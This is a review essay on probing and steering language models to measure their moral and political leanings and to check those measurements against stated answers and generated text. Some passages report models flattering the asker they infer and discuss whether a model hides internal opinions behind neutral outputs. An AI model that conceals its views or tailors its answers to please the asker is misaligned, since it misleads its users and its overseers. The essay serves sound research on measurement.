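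The direction found depends on which sentences are contrasted. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) paired 240 moral sentences, 40 for each of six moral foundations, with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. Linear probes fitted to three base models from the OLMo family separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones almost perfectly. In OLMo-2 1B, they did so even at the first layer, where four of the six probes made no errors on 16 test sentences. Differences in vocabulary probably explain much of this first-layer accuracy.

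The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 in the middle of the network. Six non-moral probes built in the same way, for properties such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the others lack, which could be moral content or just emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson mentions a control that would distinguish the two but did not run it.

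Subtracting the same neutral text from different concepts can make their directions more similar. For example, two concepts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but subtracting the neutral point (−1, −1) from both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53. Yu and colleagues subtract the same convention vignettes from every foundation in their main steering experiment, so their five vectors probably overlap partly for this reason, and steering with one could change the model's answers about the others.

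The directions also depend heavily on the texts used to fit them. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a second set of directions to 30 of the published vignettes and compared it with the first in OLMo-2 7B. The two directions for care had a similarity of only 0.19, and the two for authority 0.07. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically be within 0.02 of zero, so the agreement is above chance but weak. Using only five vignettes per foundation would lower the similarity.

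The grouping of the foundations is more important for inferring politics from moral directions. If models organised the foundations as the theory does, the individualizing directions would resemble one another more than they resemble the binding ones. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this in any layer. The test was weak, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two equal groups, so even a perfect result would have a *p*-value of 0.10. But the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth of the ten in OLMo-2 1B.

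Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes to dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations' directions, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations, and both foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this balance as the model representing a conflict it has not yet resolved. The probes can't support that interpretation, because they learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences. The labels didn't record which side should win, so the activations could contain a verdict without affecting the result.

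The zero-point problem recurred when Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to these longer texts. With the cut-offs learned from single sentences, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. But in direct comparisons, every probe scored the moral text higher than its neutral partner more than 95% of the time.

The study did not compare any of these scores with the models' moral verdicts. It did include preliminary checks of whether the directions affect what OLMo-2 7B writes. Removing a foundation's direction disturbed continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and the effect of adding it grew with the amount added. Reblitz-Richardson notes that these checks lacked a random direction for comparison and that the largest effects came from additions far outside the normal range. The results are consistent with the model using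 the directions but don't establish that it does.

### Steering answers to moral questionnaires

Yu and colleagues tested their vectors on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey written for people. They scored each item by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose steadily as they added more of its vector to the model's activations, up to 20% of an activation's usual length.

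That count is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer for each combination. They picked the layer with the steepest rise among those with a nearly linear response. Small pushes in any direction tend to produce nearly linear responses, and with many layers available, at least one will often slope the right way. A fair benchmark would be the number of random directions that pass the same selection.

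Steering with the ten closest autoencoder features usually shifted the answers more than steering with the whole vector. But in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the vector. Some of the extra effect in that model may come from disrupting the model more.

A question about political views is a better test, because the layer had already been chosen. The models rated their own views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) while the researchers pushed them toward care and away from authority. If models link the binding foundations with conservatism as people do, this should make their answers more liberal.

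| Effect of pushing toward care | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| More liberal, as predicted | 3 | 1 |
| Almost no change | 0 | 4 |
| More conservative | 4 | 2 |

Only four of the 14 models' answers shifted as predicted. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that tuning makes models less likely to describe their own politics. Tuning could explain why the answers of four tuned models didn't shift, but not why those of four base models shifted in the opposite direction. The effects were also tiny. The largest push changed the most responsive model's answer by about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present the result in the main text as recovering the link between binding foundations and conservatism.

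The same steering worked better on a questionnaire about general values, such as tradition and benevolence, where 76% of the changes had the predicted sign. Some outcomes are averages of others, so they aren't all separate evidence. These experiments measure the effect of steering, not how well a model's internal score matches its answers when it isn't steered.

Instructions can change such answers much more than steering a model's internal representations. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six open models a Norwegian moral questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. They used two control items to check whether the models were responding to the content. Three models passed, and the other three gave answers that looked close to the human average only because they were flat or middling.

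In the three models that passed, switching between a persona that valued individuals and one that valued community and tradition shifted scores by 20 to 33 points on a combined measure. A persona describing an ordinary Norwegian respondent moved scores 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. With this persona, Qwen3-8B also passed the control items when the rating scale was reversed, which it had done only about 30% of the time before. The questionnaire therefore doesn't seem to measure a fixed moral profile in that model.

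Andersen and Dichas steered the models by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for an opposite sentence and adding five times the difference at layer 15. In the two Qwen3 models, adding the loyalty vector gave all five moral foundations almost the same score. The results for Gemma 4 were less extreme but hardly more selective.

| Gemma 4 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegian average |
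|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Steered toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Steered toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering the model toward loyalty raised its scores for authority and purity even more than its score for loyalty. Steering it toward betrayal also raised its loyalty score slightly, and brought its scores much closer to the Norwegian average, mainly by lowering its unusually high scores for care and fairness. A researcher who measured only the distance from that average would have considered steering toward betrayal successful.

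The comparison is not a fair test of activation steering in general. A difference between two sentences includes everything that distinguishes them, such as tone and length, while Yu and colleagues averaged over about 200 vignettes on each side. Andersen and Dichas also used one layer and one strength for every model, and they chose the strength using NorMistral-7B, which had failed the control items. They compared two ways of changing stated answers and did not measure an internal score.

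### Finding a direction without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a model separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false, without being given either label. The researcher writes each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe then gives each version a score between 0 and 1, here *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". Training looks for the direction that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all statements:

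(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first part requires the two scores to add up to about 1, since a statement and its denial can't both be true. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy that without distinguishing the statement from its denial, so the second part requires one of the scores to be close to zero. Adding the two parts gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The statement's final score is the average of *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋, which is 0.85 in the first case.

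A probe that detected only the last word would satisfy both parts perfectly. The standard fix is to subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and to do the same for "No". Even then, the method finds whatever feature changes most consistently between the two versions, which may not be truth.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models ranging from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In one pair, the harmful statement is that women are too emotional to lead, and the safe one is that women are effective leaders in many fields. In other pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not".

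Besides the probe's accuracy, the researchers measure whether its scores contradict one another. If *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the scores for the harmful statement, their contradiction index is

*p*₊*q*₊ + *p*₋*q*₋

If the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and each "No" score is one minus the "Yes" score, the index is about 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77, because the probe scores both statements as true. A second measure compares the score for accepting the safe statement with the score for rejecting the harmful one to see whether they are similar.

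Sadiekh and colleagues found that separation varied by model and layer, that larger models separated the statements more accurately, and that instruction-tuned models were more stable. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that the two statements no longer had opposite meanings. As expected, scores got worse in models that had separated the original pairs well, but not in models without a clear separation. This is good evidence that the successful probes relied on the negation and not just on the presence of an extra word.

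Separating safe from harmful statements doesn't show that the models hold the safe view. When the two scores for a statement add up to 1, replacing each score *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the training quantity unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Unless something outside the training fixes the sign, a probe that seems to show belief in harmful statements may just have its direction reversed. The safe statements also tend to be true, inoffensive and widely approved, and some are politically coded, such as one that feminists advocate equality, so truth, approval or a left-leaning slant could each produce the same separation.

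The paper says that its measures capture signals not apparent in a model's output. Both measures are computed from activations alone, so supporting that claim requires comparing them with the judgements the model outputs on the same statements.

### Past conduct and the next choice

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) compare an internal moral score with what models choose. They asked eight instruction-tuned models to act as a named person, such as Alex, who has wrongly received a €30 credit and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt also mentions an unrelated good, bad or neutral act that Alex did the week before. Human annotators had rated these acts. The researchers recorded the probability the models gave each option and rotated the letters that labelled the options.

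The direction is the difference of means between good and neutral histories. It is a valence direction for a character's past conduct, so it doesn't represent the model's moral view of the current decision. Its AUC on held-out histories and decisions exceeded chance in every model. A good history also made the most moral option more likely in every model, but the change was statistically significant in only five.

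| Model | AUC, good against neutral history | Effect of a good history (points) | Effect of steering toward good (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.936 | 9.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.830 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.731 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.684 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.681 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.636 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.585 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

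The effects are percentage-point changes in the probability of the most moral option, and the researchers set the steering strength separately for each model. Models whose activations separate the histories better also tend to respond more to them. The rank correlation between the AUC and the effect of a good history is about 0.62, but with only eight models it would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

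La Cava and Tagarelli point out that in OLMo 2 7B the probe detects the history, but a good history raises the moral option by only 0.9 points (interval −0.4 to 2.4). They suggest that the information may be present internally without affecting the choice. However, the difference between a good and a bad history was 2.4 points in the same model (interval 0.5 to 4.5), so moral history does affect its choices, if only weakly. The probe's AUC of 0.681 isn't very high either, so the contrast between what the probe detects and what the model chooses is less sharp than it appears.

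The measured size of a steering effect can depend heavily on the choice of output measure. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering toward good at the same strength used for the other models multiplied the odds of the moral option by about 12 but raised its average probability by only 0.8 percentage points. This can happen when a probability is already near 0% or 100%. For example, multiplying the odds by 12 raises a probability of 99% to only about 99.9%.

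The steering was fairly moderate compared with Tam's. In the models where each extra good deed in the prompt kept increasing the effect, steering at the shared strength had about the same effect as adding 1.5 to 8.7 good deeds. La Cava and Tagarelli also built a control direction from pleasant events with no moral content. The moral direction had a larger effect than the control in 14 of 16 comparisons, but they had chosen the layer partly because the moral direction outperformed the control there on other examples, which favors the moral direction. When they put the same kinds of events in the prompt without steering, a good deed had a significantly larger effect than a pleasant event in only two of the eight models. In three models, a good deed by someone else also made the moral option more likely. The moral direction may therefore partly represent general positivity.

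Comparing eight averages is also a crude test of whether the internal score tracks behaviour. Each model saw 120 held-out pairs of histories and decisions, which allow a more direct test within a single model. If the score reflects what drives the choice, the histories that raise the score most should also produce the largest increases in the probability of the moral option.

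## Putting the three signals side by side

No published study seems to have measured a model's stated answers, generated content and internal score on the same political questions. Researchers have compared the signals in pairs. *Framing the Narrative* compared multiple-choice answers with open text in seven models but did not include an internal score. The answer and text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases.

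Tam had internal scores and text for the same 84 prompts, but no stated answers. The tuned model's texts were all balanced, so there was no variation in slant for the scores to match. The base model's texts seemed to follow its scores. "The Heritage Foundation promotes" scored 1.253, and the model continued in the conservative think tank's voice. "The ACLU fights for" scored −0.5, and the model continued as "we" on behalf of the civil liberties group. However, each prompt names an organisation with well-known politics, which could have determined both the score and the text. Tam also warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

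### The closest study, on motives

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) came closest to a three-way comparison, although they studied moral judgements of another person. They had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, read about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Dr Bauer either stays silent or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model then rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

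To train a probe for each motive, Wu and Shi wrote up 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the motive. They then took two readings at the token just before the model's answer: the probe's score, and the average of the digits 1 to 6 weighted by the model's probabilities. To put both on one scale, they used the texts about everyday events as reference points:

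position = (*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *r* is the reading, *r*₁ is its average on texts that state the motive, and *r*₀ is its average on texts that state the opposite motive. Suppose ratings average 4 on the texts that state the motive and 1.5 on the opposite texts. A rating of 3 then rescales to 0.6. If the probe's rescaled score for the same prompt is 0.2, the model reports more of the motive than the probe detects. A rescaled rating below the probe's score would suggest that the model suppresses the motive when it answers.

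These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic:

| Motive | Probe | Rating | Rating minus probe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |

Wu and Shi conclude that the model adds virtue when it answers but doesn't hide malice. The claim about malice is less secure, because the estimate in the last row is at the very end of its interval, as is the estimate for when Dr Bauer goes to the authorities. Unless these are misprints, the resampling that produced the intervals gave systematically higher values than the original data. One standard correction reflects the interval around the estimate, which gives −0.30 to −0.12 and would indicate slight suppression.

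The probes may also miss motives that a text only implies. When Wu and Shi added a sentence making Dr Bauer and the colleague rivals for a position, the self-interest rating rose by 0.50 but the probe's score rose by only 0.03. A sentence about patients at risk raised the rating for concern for others by 0.27 and the probe's score by 0.13. Training the probe on openly stated motives could therefore explain part of the gap for concern for others. A political probe trained on partisan tweets could similarly miss a lean that an essay only implies.

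To test generated content, Wu and Shi had the model complete a sentence explaining why an insurance employee had acted as he did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. At most 1% of the model's completions attributed his actions to a wish to harm the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of human answers. The share rose to between 55% and 93% when the story gave the employee a grudge, so the model can attribute malice when the story supplies a motive.

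The model's ratings and its free-text completions differed on duty. When the whistleblower reported inside the organisation or to the authorities, the model rated duty about as highly as people did, or higher, but only 35% of its completions named duty, compared with 72% to 74% of human answers. The format may explain this, because a survey covers every motive and a short completion may mention only one. The free text also concerned a different story, and the researchers didn't apply the probes to it, so even this study doesn't compare all three signals on the same items.

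### Forecasting votes from activations

*Reading Between the Tokens* compares models' activations with their answers on a much larger scale, and checks both against real election surveys. It uses seven models and surveys from six national elections: the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024, Germany and the Netherlands in 2021, New Zealand in 2020 and Canada in 2019. The prompts described voters by age, gender, education, income, employment and political views, and ended with words such as "I vote for the party". The analysis covered more than 24 million configurations, counting ten prompt templates and all the combinations of models, elections and attributes.

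The researchers fitted a probe for each party to policy positions from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. On held-out positions, the probes had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.96, compared with about 0.33 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The researchers then searched the feed-forward networks for fixed vectors that were unusually closely aligned with a party's probe direction or its opposite, and kept those that affected the probability of the party's name.

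Finally, they recorded how strongly each voter description activated those vectors. The score for a party is

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ *mᵢ* cos *θᵢ*

where *n* is the number of vectors kept for the party, *mᵢ* is the strength of vector *i* for this prompt, and cos *θᵢ* is its cosine similarity with the party's probe direction. Averaging the scores over many described voters gives an estimate of, for example, how a party's support is distributed across age groups. The model's probabilities for the party names give a second estimate.

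The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the survey and counted a win for the activations when theirs was closer. For ordered groups, such as age brackets, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of a party's voters are under 40, 30% are between 40 and 59, and 50% are older. The answer probabilities imply 10%, 10% and 80%, and the activations imply 30%, 30% and 40%. The running totals after the first two groups are 20 and 50 for the survey, 10 and 20 for the answer probabilities, and 30 and 60 for the activations. The distance is 10 + 30 = 40 points for the answer probabilities and 10 + 10 = 20 points for the activations, so the activations win.

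The win rate is the share of such comparisons that the activations win. The researchers chart the win rates but don't print the figures. Activations did best on age, education and employment in the United States and the United Kingdom. For political orientation, they helped most in the United Kingdom and much less in the Netherlands. Their win rate was low for views on immigration in Germany. Tuned models had higher win rates than base models in most countries. Putting the same party positions in the prompt often gave worse forecasts than using the activations, so that extra information can't fully explain the gains.

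A win rate doesn't show how large the wins are, and a forecaster needs to know beforehand which estimate to trust. The researchers propose a rule based on normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the answer probabilities are spread over *K* categories:

*H* = −(Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*) / log *K*

Normalized entropy is 1 when all the categories are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.94, while 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.58. The rule is to use the activations when the entropy is above 0.85, which is true only in the first case.

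The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks, because the researchers related entropy to the size of the gain only in cases where the activations did better. It can therefore show how large a gain is likely to be when there is one, but not whether to expect one. Testing the 0.85 cut-off on a new election would show whether it works in practice. The researchers also suggest that activations help when a tuned model puts too much probability on a few answers, which is the opposite of high entropy. If overconfidence is the problem, flattening the answer probabilities might bring some of the same improvement.

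*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies a similar idea outside politics. It uses probing to obtain a distribution over answers, then uses the spread of that distribution to decide how to handle each question. This cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy.

The election results concern how the model represents imagined voters, not the model's own politics. *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the study, gives the example of a model that answers "Party X" although it associates the described person just as strongly with Party Y. The researchers stress that their findings don't imply that models hold political beliefs.

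Simulated voters can also be a poor substitute for real ones. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used three families of open models to simulate the policy choices of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. In the main comparisons, preferences among the simulated people had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance found among the real people. A forecast can therefore get a group's average right and still greatly understate how much its members differ.

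### Reading words from the middle layers

Hu and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where a political reply changes into a neutral one. They used the logit lens, which compares a vector from a middle layer with the token vectors that the model normally uses only after its last layer. The best matches are roughly the words the model would output if the remaining layers changed nothing.

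Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact. Without steering, the model favoured "positive". When they steered layers 15 to 25 towards the political right, "negative" became the top candidate, but "subject" replaced it in the last two layers. They think the model was starting a reply such as "This is a subjective question". In Llama3-8B, "neutral" became stronger when they steered against the statement's political leaning.

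They call this guardrail behaviour and conclude that a model's stated opinion can differ from its internal one. But "negative" appeared only after they had steered the model to the right, so the result shows how late layers respond to an artificial change. In the unsteered run, no neutral word replaced a left- or right-leaning one.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words the same way the final layer does, which is often only partly true. "Negative" was also one of the two options in the question, so the middle layers may have represented it as a possible answer before the last layers determined how the sentence would begin. Repeating the test on many unsteered statements, with other words for the two options, would show whether models ordinarily replace a political answer with a neutral one.

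### A protocol for political questions

A three-way comparison needs a list of issues, with a survey question and several writing tasks for each. For the minimum wage, the model might answer whether it supports a $15 minimum, write a short essay on the subject and summarise a news story about it. The survey question and the essay request are different prompts, so they produce different activations. If the researcher takes the internal score only from the survey prompt, a loaded term there can affect both the score and the stated answer without affecting the essay, and the score will then seem to agree with the stated answer. Taking the score from both prompts avoids this.

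Each prompt also needs several wordings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* finds that a single pass through a questionnaire is not enough, particularly when the model always picks its most probable token. In that case, repeating the same prompt produces the same answer every time, which looks like stability even though a paraphrase might change the answer.

The three signals also need a common scale. Essays that the model writes as a typical Democrat and as a typical Republican can be reference points for both the ratings and the internal score. The two personas' survey answers can be reference points for the stated answers. The probe should score the persona essays as replies to the plain essay prompt, so that the persona instruction doesn't affect the activations. A score taken just before a survey answer has no such reference points, so it is safer to use only its rank across issues.

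The references must be far enough apart to be useful, so Wu and Shi required a gap of at least 0.3 rating points. Gemma's base model met this requirement with gaps of 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 in the tuned model. However, the base model's scale was so compressed that comparing the two versions was uninformative. Wu and Shi also repeated their analysis with two other choices of zero, and the results for duty and concern for others held. A political study should also repeat its analysis with other choices of zero.

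The probe should be fitted on different issues from those in the comparison. Otherwise, it may detect the slogans of a particular debate. Separating the issues also means the probe can be trained on the model's own choices, which would be circular if the same issues were used for training and testing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to Gemma-3-27B's and Qwen-3.5-122B's choices between pairs of tasks. A probe fitted to the ordinary assistant's choices also predicted the preferences of other personas. For politics, a probe could be trained on choices between policy proposals on some issues and tested against answers and essays on others.

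Finally, the researcher should check agreement in both rank and sign. In this invented example, negative numbers are on the left:

| Issue | Stated answer | Internal score, model A | Internal score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gun control | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Immigration | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Taxes | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Models A and B give the same stated answers. Model A's internal scores put the issues in the same order as its answers, for a rank correlation of 1, but every score is on the opposite side of zero from the corresponding answer. A misplaced zero point would produce this pattern. Model B's internal scores are always on the same side of zero as its answers, but the rank correlation is 0. The sides might match only because the probe gives almost any text from model B a negative score.

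Any margin of error must include uncertainty about the probe. When Wu and Shi resampled only the simulated respondents, their intervals were about ±0.01 to ±0.02. When they resampled the 70 training events and refitted the probe each time, many intervals were around ±0.2.

### How noise hides agreement

Two signals can agree perfectly and still have a modest correlation, because each measurement contains noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between issues. The correlation that a researcher observes is

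observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose essay ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and stated answers have a reliability of 0.8. Even if the underlying leans were identical, the observed correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63.

The formula follows from the variance that noise adds to each measurement. Suppose the true lean has a variance of 1 across issues and essay ratings add noise with a variance of 1. The ratings then have a total variance of 2 and a reliability of 1/2. If stated answers add noise with a variance of 0.25, their reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Because the two kinds of noise are unrelated, the covariance between the measurements is still 1, and their correlation is 1/√(2 × 1.25) = 0.63. If the leans and the noise follow normal curves centred on zero, the two signals fall on the same side in only about 72% of cases.

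The correlation of 0.58 and the 70.6% agreement in *Framing the Narrative* are close to these values. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the underlying correlation would be 0.58 / 0.63, or about 0.92. If the actual reliabilities were higher, measurement error would explain less of the disagreement.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the wordings of each prompt in half, average the results within each half and correlate the averages across issues. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Adding wordings raises reliability. If one wording has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has 0.8, provided their errors are independent.

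Unequal noise can also make the internal score appear to match one output better than the other. Suppose its true correlation is 0.8 with both stated answers and essays. If the internal score and the stated answers each have a reliability of 0.8 and the essays have 0.5, the observed correlations are 0.64 with the answers and 0.51 with the essays. This concern is realistic because *Framing the Narrative* found that multiple-choice answers were more consistent from run to run than open text.

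The correction fails when a signal hardly varies. If a tuned model writes a balanced essay on every issue, most of the differences between the ratings are noise, and no formula can recover the missing variation. The researcher can then compare only average positions.

Noise can distort averages too. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) placed base models near the centre on three political tests, although three other methods indicated a very mild left lean. The paper suggests that incoherent answers may be the reason. If random answers average 0, a model with a lean of −2 that answers half the questions at random will average −1. Repeating each test ten times, as the study did, makes this average more precise but leaves it near −1.

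### Interpreting the pattern

Once the researcher has corrected for noise, the signals can match in four main ways. Each pattern has at least two plausible explanations.

| Signals that agree | One explanation | A rival explanation | A test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | The same lean affects answers, essays and activations | Loaded wording moves all three | Swap in neutral terms and each side's preferred terms |
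| Internal score and stated answers | Training for balance keeps the lean out of essays | The probe and the survey answer share a prompt | Take the internal score from the essay prompt |
| Internal score and generated content | Answer options or the assumed asker change the stated answer | The probe detects the essay's style | Vary the options and the asker, and rewrite essays in one plain style |
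| Internal score with neither | The probe detects something other than ideology | The probe is valid, but its zero point is wrong | Check ranks, then score matched left and right texts |

A model's stated answers may differ from the other signals because they depend on who it infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that, with an ordinary survey prompt, models inferred a researcher-like asker who expected a left-leaning answer. The models rated this asker as almost centrist, averaging 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), so the answer the asker seems to expect matters more here than the asker's own politics.

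A tendency to agree with every statement can't explain the left-leaning answers in that study. On the Political Compass Test, agreeing is the right-leaning reply to 36 statements and the left-leaning reply to 20, so a model that always agreed would score slightly to the right. All six models scored strongly left. Repeating the same prompts with the asker identified as conservative, liberal or neutral would show how much of the stated lean depends on the asker, and whether the internal score changes too.

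Tam and, separately, Kim and colleagues found right-leaning averages for models with balanced or liberal text. These results look like the last row of the table, so ranks would be more informative there than averages.

Steering can show whether the probed direction affects both outputs. In Wu and Shi's study, moving an activation along the probe's own weights by up to five times the distance between the reference texts changed the rating by at most 7% of its scale. Steering with the difference of means worked better. Adding 88% of the difference for intent to harm brought the model's average rating for that motive to the human level. The duty rating barely changed until the push reached 80% of the difference, then fell steeply. Both pushes also changed the ratings of other motives. A political study would therefore need to report how steering affects every issue and both outputs, because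 a push that corrects the stated answer on the minimum wage could also change the model's essays on immigration.

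## Whether a disagreement reveals a hidden opinion

When a model's internal score and its outputs disagree, the score does not necessarily show what the model really thinks. Several researchers come close to saying it does, including Hu and colleagues in their account of guardrail behaviour. Sadiekh and colleagues call their probe's scores latent beliefs, although they note that the scores are relative activation strengths "interpreted as beliefs". Tam describes the tuned Llama's neutrality as "a mask" with the partisan geometry intact behind it.

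Tam's claim is narrower than the image suggests, because what lies behind this mask is an ability to write like a partisan. Getting from a probe to a hidden opinion takes a longer argument:

1. The probe responds to political content, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
2. That content is the model's own stance.
3. The stance guides what the model writes and chooses.
4. Where an output differs from the stance, the output therefore conceals it.

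There is fairly good evidence that language models' internal representations carry political content, since directions in their activations fitted to lawmakers' ideology also rank news outlets by political slant. It is less clear whether these directions reflect the model's own opinion or its knowledge of other people's views.

### Representing a view without holding it

A historian of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that divided Britain in the 1840s, may be able to write a convincing speech for a free trader and another for a landowner. To do this, the historian has to keep track of which side each speech is on. A brain scan that detected this information would give opposite readings during the two speeches, but it would not reveal the historian's own view of tariffs.

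During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of speeches, leaflets and columns from every political side, and it predicts better if its activations encode which side wrote the text. Any competent model should therefore have a direction in its activations that represents party, whether or not the model has a stance.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has political views of its own. If probes would find a party direction in 95% of models with such views and in 95% of models without them, finding one leaves the chance at 30%. Now take a test that 80% of models with views would pass and only 20% of the others. Passing it would raise the chance to

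(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

A probe trained on party labels is much closer to the first kind of test.

Steering doesn't show whether a model has a hidden opinion. It can show that the model uses a representation of slant when it writes, but a model with no stance would need to use one too. Similarly, if someone could switch a historian's sense of which side a speech was on partway through writing it, the rest of the speech would argue the other way, and the historian's own opinion would still be unknown.

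Arguing that a disagreement between a model's internal representations and its outputs reveals a hidden opinion requires an account of what would make a stance the model's own. There are at least three such accounts, and they differ on what a hidden opinion could be.

### A stance as a pattern of behaviour

On one account, to have a belief is to tend to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. Someone who wants more jobs and believes that a higher minimum wage destroys them will tend to argue and vote against raising it. Interpretationism, a closely related view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough.

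On either version, the internal score is at most a cause of the stance. A model that is even-handed in everything it does has no right-wing opinion, even if a weighted sum of its activations is positive. A model can still have a hidden opinion, because a tendency may show only in some settings. For example, it might write balanced essays but consistently rank job applicants by their politics. Researchers would discover this by observing more of the model's behaviour.

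Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this account into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of survey experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number *z* to each case, between 0 and 1, which had to account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula was

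logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* are constants for each prompt. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 4, a case with *z* = 0.6 gets a "yes" about 84% of the time. With *b* = 0.5, it gets one only 55% of the time, so the belief barely affects the decision.

Estimates of *z* from a model's probability answers were used to predict its decisions, and estimates from its decisions were used to predict its probability answers. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of correct ranking, where guessing gives 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

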